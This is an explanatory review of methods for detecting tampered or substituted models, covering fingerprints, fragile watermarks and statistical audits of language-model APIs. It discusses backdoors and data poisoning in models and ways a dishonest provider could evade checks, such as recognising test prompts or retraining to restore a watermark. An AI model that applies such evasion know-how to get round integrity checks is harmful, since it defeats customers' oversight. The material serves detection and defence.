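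Gao and colleagues planted backdoors in three models by training them on ten marked pictures along with normal ones. Between 92.6% and 99.6% of the pairs detected the change. Two pictures from the best older method they tested detected it between 48.5% and 86.1% of the time.

The pairs also reacted to extremely slight retraining. With a learning rate of one ten-billionth, 49.7% of pairs still detected a change to the CIFAR-10 model. A weight of 0.05 in the usual 32-bit format can change only in steps of about four billionths, so many updates at that learning rate would be too small to store. The pairs may be too sensitive, because they might also react if the provider moved an untampered model to a different graphics processor. Gao and colleagues ran their experiments on a single processor.

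The pairs were worse at detecting 8-bit compression. On CIFAR-10, they detected it 44.7% of the time, compared with 54.7% or 64.0% for two pictures from older methods. One picture from each pair detected it 41.3% of the time on its own, so the second added very little. The low detection rate is puzzling because compression alters nearly every weight, and almost any movement of the boundary should change the label of one picture or the other. Gao and colleagues suggest that the older methods benefited from combining unrelated pictures, but this doesn't explain why more than half of their own pairs missed the change.

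### Why ties cause trouble in language models

A language model is near a tie when the two highest-scoring next tokens for a prompt have almost the same logit. But an untampered model that samples tokens at random will sometimes answer with one and sometimes with the other. The randomness depends on the temperature T, a number by which the service divides the logits before applying softmax. A lower temperature makes the model choose the highest-scoring token more consistently.

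In *RESF*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025) tried PublicCheck on a language model with half a billion parameters, treating the most likely token as the label. It detected only 11 to 14% of poisoned models and often raised false alarms on intact ones. The group's two fingerprinting methods from 2025 therefore don't look for ties.

One of them, from *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025), looks for prompts that produce large activations just before the final layer. As in SDBF, large activations magnify the effect of a change in the weights they multiply. Bai and colleagues argue that making a prompt more sensitive to changes in one layer also makes it more sensitive to changes in the others, and an experiment on one small model supported this. They therefore don't calculate the sensitivity to every weight, which cut the average time to make a prompt by 71.5%.

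To allow for randomness, ESF records the approved model's 50 most likely first tokens and raises an alarm if the suspect model answers with any other token. In tests on five open models with up to 8 billion parameters, a single prompt detected fine-tuning, backdoors and compression at least 43.4% of the time, and five prompts detected them at least 99.2% of the time.

The test raised no false alarms when the service chose from at most 50 tokens. When the service could choose from 100, the false-positive rate was 11.2% with one prompt and 2.8% with five. The rate with five prompts should be higher, because any of them can raise an alarm. A customer who doesn't know the service's settings therefore can't rely on either figure.

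RESF, the other method, has almost the opposite aim to a tie. It looks for a prompt x that maximises

J(x) = ‖∇H(x)‖ − λH(x)

where H is the entropy of the next-token probabilities and ∇H describes how quickly it changes with each weight. Low entropy means the approved model nearly always gives the same token, which limits false alarms. An even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, while a 98% to 2% split has an entropy of 0.10. An exact two-way tie does badly on both parts of the formula, because entropy is then at a peak and its rate of change is zero.

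RESF sends each prompt up to 100 times. It raises an alarm if a token outside the recorded list appears too early, or if a test on the whole distribution finds a difference that a change of temperature can't explain. With five prompts, it detected at least 96.4% of the altered models in each test, with false-positive rates of up to 0.54%. When a model had been trained on poisoned data for only ten steps, RESF detected the change 37.7% of the time with one prompt and 98.8% with five. Five independent prompts that each had a 37.7% chance of detecting the change would together reach only about 91%, so the 98.8% figure needs some explanation.

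With both methods, preparing the prompts is slow and requires the model's weights. On two data-centre graphics processors, ESF needed about five minutes per prompt for an 8-billion-parameter model, so making all 2,500 candidates one at a time would take almost nine days. RESF took about eight hours to make 100 prompts for a 7-billion-parameter model. A check with ESF needs five short replies, while RESF may need 500. Neither method was tested on a live commercial service.

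### Using tied tokens at low temperature

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses ties by setting the temperature as low as the service allows. Suppose two tokens are exactly tied and a change to the model raises one logit by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability of that token rises from 50% to only 50.25%, which would take a huge number of queries to detect. At a temperature of 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to 99.995%.

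They measure how easy a small change is to detect with a signal-to-noise ratio. With only two possible tokens, its square is

p(1 − p)d² / T²

where p is the probability of one token and d is the rate at which the change to the weights moves the two logits apart. In an exact tie, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. If one token is ahead, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T², and the ratio falls to zero. Low temperature therefore makes tied prompts extremely sensitive and all others useless for detecting small changes.

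Chauvin and colleagues found many exact ties, which ought to be extremely rare. They attribute the ties to the limited precision of computer arithmetic and to variation between runs. The small numerical differences that can cause false alarms in other checks are useful here because they reveal which prompts are close to a tie.

The B3IT method needs no access to the weights or log probabilities. The customer sends random short prompts three times each and keeps those whose first token varies. The customer then records 50 answers to each of five such prompts. For every later check, the customer collects three new answers per prompt and measures how far the token frequencies have moved from the recorded ones.

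If an unchanged model is equally likely to output either of two tokens, it will give the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time, so seeing this on one prompt is poor evidence of a change. The chance of it happening on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%.

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on altered versions of nine open models, which they made by retraining the models, deleting weights or adding noise. They rated each method by the probability that it gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for guessing. B3IT reached 0.9, and 0.87 when the change was a single training step. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. At a similar cost, the best alternative that uses only text reached 0.61, and raising that to 0.88 cost $67 a year.

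Checking every hour means 8,760 checks a year, so a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about 88 false alarms a year. On live services, Chauvin and colleagues therefore looked for lasting changes, in which the average difference stayed below a threshold for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. This rule would miss a provider that switches to a cheaper model for a few hours at busy times.

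They searched for tied prompts on 131 services from 34 providers, choosing only inexpensive ones, and found at least one on 78% of the services. In an earlier trial, they checked 53 services once a day for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different model with 14 billion parameters. Two others may reflect a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model. Without the providers' records, nobody can say how many of the remaining five were real or how many changes the method missed. Hourly monitoring of these services would have cost an average of $0.52 each per year.

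B3IT compares a service's current answers with its earlier ones, so it can't show whether the provider was running the advertised model when the customer recorded the first answers. Using prompts that produce ties on a trusted copy of the model would only partly solve this. Chauvin and colleagues found that a prompt that produced a tie on one provider's version of a model was more likely to do so on another's, but the link was far from perfect. B3IT also can't distinguish tampering from a routine software update.

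### Sensitive inputs are easier to recognise

A dishonest provider that recognises a test input can answer it with the original model and use the altered one for everybody else. Providers can recognise these inputs because tampering changes the model's outputs on them more than on ordinary inputs. Hoque and colleagues tested five schemes (sensitive samples, PublicCheck, IBSF, SDBF and MiSentry) and found that all five lost their query savings this way when the provider knew the scheme.

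Making test inputs look more natural can make them less effective at detecting tampering. ESF's original prompts are gibberish, with an average perplexity (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text) of 5.6 million, compared with about 20 for ordinary instructions. When Bai and colleagues required the prompts to stay close in meaning to ordinary text, perplexity fell to 66, but the detection rate also fell, to 27.6% with one prompt and 93.4% with five, below the lowest rates in their main tests. They argue that the original prompts are still practical because cloud platforms mostly look for harmful content, not unnatural wording. This may be true of providers that aren't expecting a test, but a provider with something to hide may look for unnatural wording too.

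## Watermarks that break when a model is changed

With sensitive samples and near-tie pictures, the owner leaves the model unchanged and searches for inputs that happen to react to changes in the weights. The owner can also choose the inputs first and train the model to give them set answers alongside its normal task, in effect planting a harmless backdoor. These answers form a fragile watermark, and the inputs are its triggers. If the answers change later, somebody has modified the model.

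Ownership watermarks often use triggers too, but like other ownership tests they have to survive changes to the model. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) reports that its ownership mark survived up to 100 passes of fine-tuning in every test. Fine-tuning like this should break a fragile watermark.

### Moving trigger images to the edge of a class

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Fragile Neural Network Watermarking with Trigger Image Set*, start with a secret key that generates a set of pseudo-random images. Image number i gets the label i mod C, the remainder after dividing i by the number of classes C. In a ten-class model, image 13 therefore belongs to class 3. The owner then fine-tunes the finished model, alternating between two stages:

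1. Train on a tenth of the original training pictures and all the trigger images, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the right class.
2. Train on the trigger images alone, with the loss −log p + α · Var(P), where Var(P) is the variance of the probabilities of all the classes.

Training stops when the model labels every trigger image correctly and its accuracy on ordinary pictures reaches a level chosen by the owner. The table shows how the variance term works for two possible answers to one trigger image in a ten-class model. Both answers are correct, and training favours the one with the lower loss.

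| Probabilities | −log p | Variance | Loss with α = 0 | Loss with α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 for the right class, 0.01 for each other class | 0.09 | 0.0729 | 0.09 | 7.38 |
| 0.19 for the right class, 0.09 for each other class | 1.66 | 0.0009 | 1.66 | 1.75 |

When α is 100, training favours a near-tie between classes, while the first term in the loss keeps the correct class slightly ahead. A small change to the weights can then alter the label, which makes tampering detectable. Setting α to zero removes the other term, so training favours a confident answer. According to Zhu and colleagues, this produces a robust watermark, which can be used to prove ownership.

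To check the model, the verifier sends the trigger images and raises an alarm if any label is wrong. Zhu and colleagues also count how many trigger images land in each class and measure how much more uneven the counts have become. This second measure can't detect anything that the label check misses, because the counts change only if some label does, and they stay the same if two images swap labels. It is more useful as a rough guide to how serious the change is.

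Zhu and colleagues watermarked image classifiers trained on three data sets. Watermarking lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points. They then fine-tuned the watermarked models on five sets of pictures. Two sets were unpoisoned and consisted of the original training pictures and extra pictures of the same kind. The other three were poisoned, one with mislabelled pictures, one with a visible backdoor pattern, and one with a clean-label backdoor. On CIFAR-10, each poisoned set contained only 75 poisoned pictures, or 0.15% of the training set.

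Accuracy on the trigger images fell with all five sets, and fell faster with the three poisoned ones. The watermark therefore detects modification, but it would also flag a model whose owner had only continued training it on the original pictures.

### Triggers for models that produce pictures

Robinette, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Trigger-Based Fragile Model Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks*, applied the idea to models that output pictures instead of labels. They trained seven networks to output solid green for any picture with a small purple square in the top left corner, and to reproduce all other pictures. They scored how closely the output matched the expected green image, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), and treated any score below 0.95 as a broken watermark.

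Across three data sets, every network scored at least 0.998 before modification and at most 0.55 after one pass of fine-tuning, while two ownership watermarks stayed at 1. When the trigger produced a small coloured patch instead of a solid block, some scores were still about 0.87 after fine-tuning, because most of the picture was unaffected.

This training method does not push the watermark towards a boundary, so the watermark may break only under fairly large changes. Robinette and colleagues trained the networks for ten passes, then tested fine-tuning for one and five passes and overwriting the watermark with a new one. They did not test smaller changes, such as a flipped bit or a few training steps.

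### Marks hidden in the weights

An owner can also hide a mark in the weights, where a verifier with white-box access can read it. *DeepiSign-G* (2024) hides data in a mathematical transformation of the weights. The verifier recovers the data and checks its hash. In one test, this check revealed a trojan in a text classifier.

A verifier who can read the weights could hash them instead of checking a watermark, as long as the approved hash is available. In *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking*, Gao, Cheng and Yin (2024) note that one weight-based scheme doesn't detect all tampering, and call for better comparisons with cryptographic methods. Several watermarking schemes can also locate the altered block of weights, and a few can partly restore it.

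### Tolerating permitted changes

A semi-fragile watermark is meant to survive permitted changes to a model and break only under malicious ones. *Semi-Fragile Neural Network Watermarking Based on Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports an accuracy of up to 100% in detecting malicious tampering, and above 75% in tolerating fine-tuning, pruning (deleting weights) and quantisation. The method generates test pictures for an existing model without altering it, so it is closer to a fingerprint than a watermark.

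According to Gao, Cheng and Yin, the method generates each picture X with the loss

L(F(X), T) + α · ‖S(X) − S(M)‖

where F(X) is the model's output, T is the label, S gives the logits, and M is an ordinary picture of class T. The first term concerns the label, and the second makes the model's scores resemble those for an ordinary picture. The aim is to place X far enough from the boundary that a permitted change leaves its label alone, but close enough that tampering changes it.

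Suppose the top class leads the second by 0.5 on such a picture. Compression that reduces the lead by 0.2 leaves the label unchanged, while a backdoor that reduces it by 1 changes the label. But a legitimate update that reduces it by 0.7 also changes the label, and a subtle backdoor that reduces it by 0.1 doesn't. Whether the label changes depends on the size and direction of the shift, not its cause. Gao, Cheng and Yin identify a related weakness in that the right value of α is hard to find and varies between situations.

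The published figures also allow for many false alarms. If 75% means that three-quarters of permitted updates pass, the other quarter set off an alarm. Nearly all alarms would then be false if tampering is rare. The 75% is a lower limit, so the true rate may be higher, but the 100% is a best case.

A second scheme from the same group, *Semi-fragile neural network watermarking for content authentication and tampering localization* (2024), also hides information about blocks of weights in the test pictures. The owner can use this to find the altered block, with an average accuracy above 99.42%, and repair only that part, but the location of a change doesn't show whether anyone authorised it.

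*Intrinsic Examples* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) was an earlier attempt to distinguish compression from attacks. In its scenario, a client gives a model to an engineer who compresses it for a small device. The method starts from random pixels and adjusts them to make the model confident of a chosen class, which puts the picture well inside the class instead of near its edge. One version also changes the weights at random during the search, so that the finished picture keeps its class when the weights change slightly.

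Wang, Zhao and colleagues accept any compressed model that preserves the original function. They found that accuracy on their test pictures drops sharply once heavy compression has lowered ordinary test accuracy by about 2%. Accepting models that preserve the function is sensible when the concern is an engineer compressing a model too much, but a competent backdoor also preserves the function on ordinary pictures. The researchers say their method also detects malicious retraining and injected faults, but this detection has to depend on side effects of the attack, which an attacker can try to reduce.

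### Monitoring a model during further training

In 2023, Hoque and colleagues proposed a watermark for models that keep learning from new data, such as those that monitor water quality or a power grid. The owner generates random inputs with random labels and trains the model on them together with the original data. The owner then keeps the inputs whose random labels the model predicts after this training but did not predict before it. A sample of these becomes the secret key set. Because large networks have spare capacity, Hoque and colleagues expect the model to remember the key set while it learns new data.

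The paper claims that the method can monitor integrity during further training, but its one table of results includes no marked model after further training or after an attack. The table shows how key length affects a model that classifies water as drinkable or not. As the key grew from 10 inputs to 100, the marked model's ordinary accuracy fell from 67.1% to 61.1%. Unmarked models matched 84.0% of the key labels with the shortest key and 63.0% with the longest. With only two classes, random guessing would match about half.

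A watermark that survives honest training will probably also survive malicious training of similar strength, so an intruder could add a backdoor without disturbing the key set. The check could still show that a model descends from the marked one and that nobody has replaced it entirely, which is close to what an ownership watermark shows.

### Honest and malicious fine-tuning

Both kinds of fine-tuning adjust the weights in the same way, to reduce errors on whatever data the model receives. With cross-entropy, each picture pushes up the logit of its labelled class with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that class. The strength is 0.02 when p is 0.98, and 0.99 when p is 0.01.

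Training on a stop sign that an attacker has labelled "speed limit" changes the model's weights a lot, because the model's prediction differs from the label. This may be why Zhu and colleagues' watermark broke faster with poisoned data. But a legitimate picture of a snow-covered stop sign also causes a large change if the model currently misreads it, and owners most want to add such pictures. Zhu and colleagues note that the legitimate pictures in their experiment were the same as, or similar to, the original training data. Their experiment therefore separates familiar data from unfamiliar data at least as much as legitimate data from malicious data.

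A fairer test would fine-tune copies of a model for the same number of steps, some on poisoned pictures and some on clean pictures of a new kind. The number of steps matters because accuracy on the trigger images falls in every case. A long honest update and a short malicious one could reduce that accuracy to the same level, and a verifier who sees only the result can't tell how long the provider trained.

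Some owners may prefer to define permitted updates by their form. In *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) let the verifier limit the difference between the new and original weights by its overall size, the number of weights changed, or its rank. The rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build the table of changes. Such a rule is precise, but Shang and colleagues state that it doesn't guarantee benign behaviour. For example, the one-bit backdoor described earlier changes a single weight, so the difference has a rank of 1 and would satisfy any rule that allows at least one changed weight.

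*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) examines how benign fine-tuning can damage a language model's safety training. An owner might want to be alerted to such damage even though nobody attacked the model.

For now, the most reliable method is probably to approve each update separately, test the new version and then embed a new fragile watermark. Any later mismatch means that somebody has changed the approved version, so the watermark doesn't need to distinguish malicious changes from legitimate ones.

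### Altering the model and protecting the key

Embedding a watermark requires training data and access to the weights, and the owner must do it before release. It also changes the model slightly, so the model needs testing again. To avoid the usual loss of accuracy, *Neural network fragile watermarking with no model performance degradation* (2022) trains a separate network to generate triggers for the unaltered classifier. Embedding a watermark does, however, let the owner choose the triggers and their answers instead of having to search for suitable ones.

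Zhu and colleagues' scheme depends on keeping one key secret. Anyone who obtains it can regenerate the images and, because the labels follow a simple rule, the right answers. A dishonest provider could then retrain the tampered model until it gives those answers again.

It may be possible to repair a watermark even without the key. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) found that retraining on the original clean data, without showing the model the triggers again, partly restored ownership watermarks that fine-tuning had weakened. A provider with the original data could try this on a fragile watermark after tampering, but a watermark that depends on near-ties may be harder to restore.

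Even if the key stays secret, pseudo-random images with near-tied scores may be as easy for a provider to recognise as the fingerprints that Hoque and colleagues tested in 2026.

### Language models

In their 2024 survey, Gao, Cheng and Yin found that work on fragile watermarks had concentrated on image classifiers. Hu and colleagues note that random sampling makes these watermarks harder to check in language models. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 is instead about ownership or tracing generated text.

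Some watermarks are fragile by accident. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) found that after ordinary fine-tuning, a watermark applied to all of a model's text was much harder to detect than one applied only to its French text. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) fine-tuned two watermarked language models on public web text for 1,000 steps. Its own watermark was still detectable in 60.4% of one model's texts and 65.5% of the other's, compared with 17.2% and 18.6% for the weakest alternative. The paper used the same training recipe to represent a customer's benign fine-tuning and a thief's attempt to remove the watermark, so a faded watermark shows that the model was trained further but not whether the training was meant to remove it.

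*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a method that puts a robust and a fragile signal into each token a model generates. A reader with the keys can then classify a text as intact, tampered with or unmarked. The method detects later edits to the text, not changes to the model, so a provider that swapped the model but kept applying the watermark could still produce text that passes as intact.

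Other recent work examines the update instead of embedding a mark. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) explores whether a language model can review an update from a one-page summary of the weight changes. *CANARY* (2026) measures shifts in internal activations on a set of unlabelled prompts, and raises an alarm when the shift is more than two standard deviations above the average for clean fine-tuning. It separated clean from harmful fine-tuning perfectly when only 1% of the training data was harmful.

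This is better evidence than the image experiments because the comparison is with cleanly fine-tuned models instead of an untouched one. However, CANARY needs white-box access, and it tests for harmful training data, not every kind of backdoor. It was also less reliable when fine-tuning was limited to low-rank changes. With a rank of 4, the probability that a contaminated model scored higher than a clean one fell to about 0.83. Low-rank updating is a common way to customise language models and takes little compute, so an attacker could easily use it.

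## Comparing samples of text from language-model services

A customer who can't see a language model's weights can compare a service's output with text from a trusted source. The source may be the customer's own copy of an open model, the developer's official service, or the same service at an earlier date. The provider doesn't have to cooperate.

### Why one different reply proves nothing

Most services sample each token at random, so a single different reply isn't evidence of tampering. If a model answers a question with A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time, there is a 37.5% chance (2 × 0.75 × 0.25) that two of its replies differ.

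Setting the temperature to zero removes this intended randomness but not the rounding differences described earlier. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models questions with one-word answers, repeating each question three times at temperature zero. The answers all matched for 90.4% of model-question combinations when the same provider handled the repetitions, and for 84.5% when Bruckner pooled answers from different providers.

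The customer therefore compares the distribution of replies from the trusted source, P, with the distribution from the service, Q. The customer collects a sample from each and runs a two-sample test, whose null hypothesis is that P and Q are the same for every prompt in the test.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

One way to measure the difference between two samples is to check whether replies resemble others from their own sample more than they resemble replies from the other. A kernel k is a function that scores the resemblance of two replies. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

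MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are replies from P, y and y′ are replies from Q, and E is the average over all such pairs.

Suppose the trusted model replies A, A, A, B to a prompt and the service replies A, B, B, B. The simplest kernel is 1 if two replies match and 0 if they don't. If the customer picks a reply at random from the first sample, puts it back and picks again, the two match with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 0.625, and the same is true for the second sample. A reply from the first sample matches one from the second with probability (3/4)(1/4) + (1/4)(3/4) = 0.375. The squared discrepancy is therefore 0.625 + 0.625 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.5.

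This calculation compares some replies with themselves, which makes small samples look more different than they are. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) leaves out these self-comparisons, which lowers the result in the example to 0.25.

Exact matching works for one-word answers but not for longer text. If two replies from the same model have a 90% chance of matching at each token, 50-token replies will be identical only about 0.5% of the time, so nearly all the scores would be zero, whichever model wrote the replies. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions where two replies have the same token or character, which they call a Hamming kernel. "A small red car" and "a small blue car" match at three of four words, so they score 3 instead of 0.

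The Hamming kernel is quick to calculate but sensitive to shifts. "Just a small red car" and "a small red car" don't match at any position, because the extra word shifts all the others. The kernel can also completely miss some differences between distributions. Gao and colleagues accept this because the Hamming kernel needed fewer samples in their experiments than kernels that can, in principle, detect any difference.

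### From a distance to a p-value

Two samples from the same model usually have a nonzero discrepancy, so the customer needs to know how large it could be by chance. A permutation test, like the one for CKA scores, can estimate this. If the two models are the same, it makes no difference which of them wrote which reply, so the customer can pool the replies, then repeatedly divide them into two groups at random and recalculate the discrepancy. The p-value is the share of these divisions that give a discrepancy at least as large as the original one.

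The eight replies in the example include four As and four Bs, and there are 70 ways to divide them into two groups of four. In 36 of these, each group has two As and the squared discrepancy is zero. In the other 34, it is 0.5 or more. The p-value is therefore 34/70, or about 0.49, so these replies provide no evidence that the models differ.

With 40 replies from each model in the same proportions, the squared discrepancy would still be 0.5, but only about 1 in 67,000 divisions would give a result that large. The discrepancy measures how different the samples are, while the p-value also depends on how many replies the customer has collected. With enough replies, even a trivial difference would give a tiny p-value.

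### Testing commercial services

Gao and colleagues first tried their test on altered versions of five open models. They made four versions of each model, three with lower precision and one that added a watermark to the text. They gave the models the beginnings of Wikipedia passages in five languages and collected continuations of up to 50 tokens. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies per prompt, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% at a significance level of 0.05. It had much less power to distinguish 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, a difference that most customers wouldn't mind.

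A study in the summer of 2024 tested 31 commercial services from nine providers, all offering versions of Meta's Llama models. To allow for ordinary differences in precision, it compared each service with both the full-precision weights and a 16-bit version, and counted a test as failed only if the service differed from both. It repeated each test with ten sets of replies and judged a service to differ from the published weights only if at least half the tests failed. Eleven of the 31 services did. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

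Every Perplexity service failed, and Perplexity's replies to the same prompt were less varied than those from the published weights. Its version of one Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Several of Amazon's services also failed, while all of Together AI's passed. Liang co-founded Together AI, but the researchers didn't share their results with any provider before publication.

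A service can fail the test without giving worse answers. On a set of programming problems, larger discrepancies correlated only moderately with larger differences in accuracy (R² = 0.39). At the time, only two of the nine providers disclosed optimisations that could change the replies, so customers had little chance of knowing why a service had failed.

### Ranking each reply among trusted ones

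The Hamming test requires several replies to each prompt, and a provider might notice a customer who keeps repeating the same question. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt to the service only once. They use prompts from real conversations, and the customer needs a local copy of the advertised model. The test has five steps:

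1. Send 100 different prompts to the service and collect one reply to each.
2. Generate 100 replies to each prompt with the local copy.
3. Score every reply by how far down the local copy's list of likely next tokens its words tend to be. The score is the logarithm of the average rank.
4. Find the position of the service's reply among the 100 local replies to the same prompt.
5. Test whether the 100 positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

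If a reply scores higher than a of the m local replies and ties with b of them, its position is

r = (a + U·b) / m

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. For example, if 62 of 100 local replies have lower scores, six tie and U is 0.5, the position is 0.65. A reply from the genuine model is equally likely to land anywhere. A compressed or altered model may choose words that the local copy considers less likely, which pushes many positions towards 1.

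For the last step, Zhu and colleagues use the Cramér–von Mises statistic. With n positions sorted from lowest to highest, it is

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

Evenly spread positions would fall at the fractions (2i − 1)/(2n), which are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 for four prompts. Positions of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a statistic of 0.02, while 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61.

Zhu and colleagues compared their test with the Hamming test, allowing each 100 requests to the service. The Hamming test used ten prompts with ten replies each. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that went to an altered model from none to all, and averaged each test's power over that range.

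| Alteration | Rank-based test | Hamming test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion weights), 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion), 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral (7 billion), 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.2, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules (six cases) | 0.858 to 0.895 | 0.753 to 0.816 |

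These averages include cases in which the provider altered few or no replies, so they can't be compared with the 77.4% that Gao and colleagues measured for complete replacement. The Hamming test scored higher than the rank-based test on two of the three 8-bit models, although Zhu and colleagues write that their rank-based test did better in all settings. For 8-bit Gemma and Mistral, the rank-based test's average power was no higher than its significance level of 0.05, so it was no better than guessing.

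The rank-based test reduces suspicious requests more than it reduces computing. For 100 paid requests, the customer has to generate 10,000 replies locally. This rules out testing a closed model whose weights only the company has, whereas the Hamming test works with any trusted source of text. Zhu and colleagues haven't tested whether a provider could recognise their prompts as an audit.

The researchers' tests of live services revealed a weakness in the Hamming kernel. In every trial, the Hamming test flagged one service that hosted Mistral, while the rank-based test flagged it in only 19% of trials. The service had left out the space at the start of each reply, which moved every character by one position. After the researchers put the space back, the Hamming test flagged the service in 21% of trials.

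### Honest services with different settings

Providers run the same model in different ways. They choose their own temperatures, add default instructions (a system prompt), or apply penalties that discourage a model from repeating itself. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, treats all of these settings as legitimate, so its null hypothesis covers many distributions instead of one. The paper reports that a model developer's own service applied a repetition penalty and passed the audit only because the permitted settings included such penalties.

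Allowing for more settings makes a test less powerful. *API-TAIL* reports that adapted versions of the Hamming and rank-based tests had zero power when a provider answered 10% of 200 requests with a cheaper model. The adapted tests had thresholds high enough to accommodate 16 to 19 permitted configurations.

The method proposed in the paper looks for individual replies that don't fit. For each token t in a reply, it calculates the surprisal sₜ, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a local copy of the advertised model gives to that token. It compares this with Hₜ, the average surprisal of tokens that the copy would choose at the same point, and σₜ², their variance. The score of the reply is

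z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √Σσₜ²

A reply with a total surprisal of 58 scores 3.6 if 40 is normal and the standard deviation is 5. Because an honest provider's settings tend to shift the scores of the whole batch, the method adjusts the copy's temperature until the scores center on about zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. A few replies from another model should stand out even after this adjustment.

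On 26 services believed to be honest, the false-positive rate never exceeded 6.9%. When 10% of 200 replies came from a smaller-capacity relative of Google's Gemma 4, the method's power was 89% for replies of up to 30 tokens and 100% for longer ones. An older version of the Chinese model Qwen was harder to detect, with a power of 33% for short replies and 69% for long ones. But when the long replies came from a different provider's copy of the same older Qwen model, the power was zero. A test's power can therefore depend on a substitute's settings as well as its weights.

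### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Long replies cost more and give an honest provider's settings more chances to alter the text, so some methods use questions with one-word answers. Language models are poor at choosing at random. When Bruckner asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, and Qwen3-Max chose 42 every time. The frequencies of such answers form a fingerprint of the model. Unlike the fingerprints described earlier, these don't depend on inputs designed to be sensitive to small changes.

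Bruckner used ten tasks, such as naming a colour or flipping a coin, in four languages, and asked most models each of the 40 questions 30 times. The distance between two sets of answers is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence with base-2 logarithms. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. For the samples A, A, A, B and A, B, B, B, the result is 0.19.

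Averaged over the questions, the median distance was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.463 between different models. With the threshold set so that both kinds of error were equally common, the test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. With eight questions, or about 120 requests, the error rate was 10.6%. The whole survey of 165 models cost less than $35.

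These error rates are for answers collected from the same services over the same period. When Bruckner compared different providers' versions of the same model, the median distance rose to 0.227. Ten of the 34 pairs of providers were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Since the other 95% of pairs of different models also exceed that threshold, this doesn't show that the ten differ more than two distinct models typically do, as Bruckner writes. The strongest anomaly was Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model. Its answers were as close to those of an open Qwen model as two halves of one model's answers usually are. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation.

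Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, designed a similar check for relays, companies that pass customers' requests on to other companies' models. The auditor asks five multiple-choice questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted service. A chi-squared test gives a p-value for each question, and the Cauchy combination test merges them:

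T = average of tan(π(½ − pⱼ))

p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

This lets one revealing question outweigh several uninformative ones. If four questions each have a p-value of 0.5 and the fifth has 0.001, T is about 64 and the combined p-value is 0.005.

Miao and colleagues tested every pairing of 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. For the four models they examined most closely, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct with 250 requests. Each audit of these models cost between $0.003 and $0.048. They also simulated relays that sent only some requests to a substitute, and estimated the substitute's share from the mixture of answers. When half the requests went to the substitute, the typical error was about six percentage points with 50 answers per question. They tested only known services and simulations, so nobody yet knows how well the method would work on a real relay that tries to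 hide a substitution.

### Repeated checks and false alarms

Hourly checks with a 1% false-positive rate would give about 88 false alarms a year. If the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first week would be 82%. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in a year to 1% would require a significance level of about one in a million per check. A permutation test would need around a million shuffles to reach such a small p-value, and a check that strict would miss most small changes.

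Sequential testing avoids this by combining evidence from one check to the next. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes this as betting against the null hypothesis. The bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes their whole fortune on each check, at odds that would be fair if nothing had changed. If the model is unchanged, the bettor can't make money on average, so a large fortune is evidence of a change. If the alarm goes off when the fortune reaches 1/α, the chance that an unchanged model ever triggers it is at most α, however often the customer checks.

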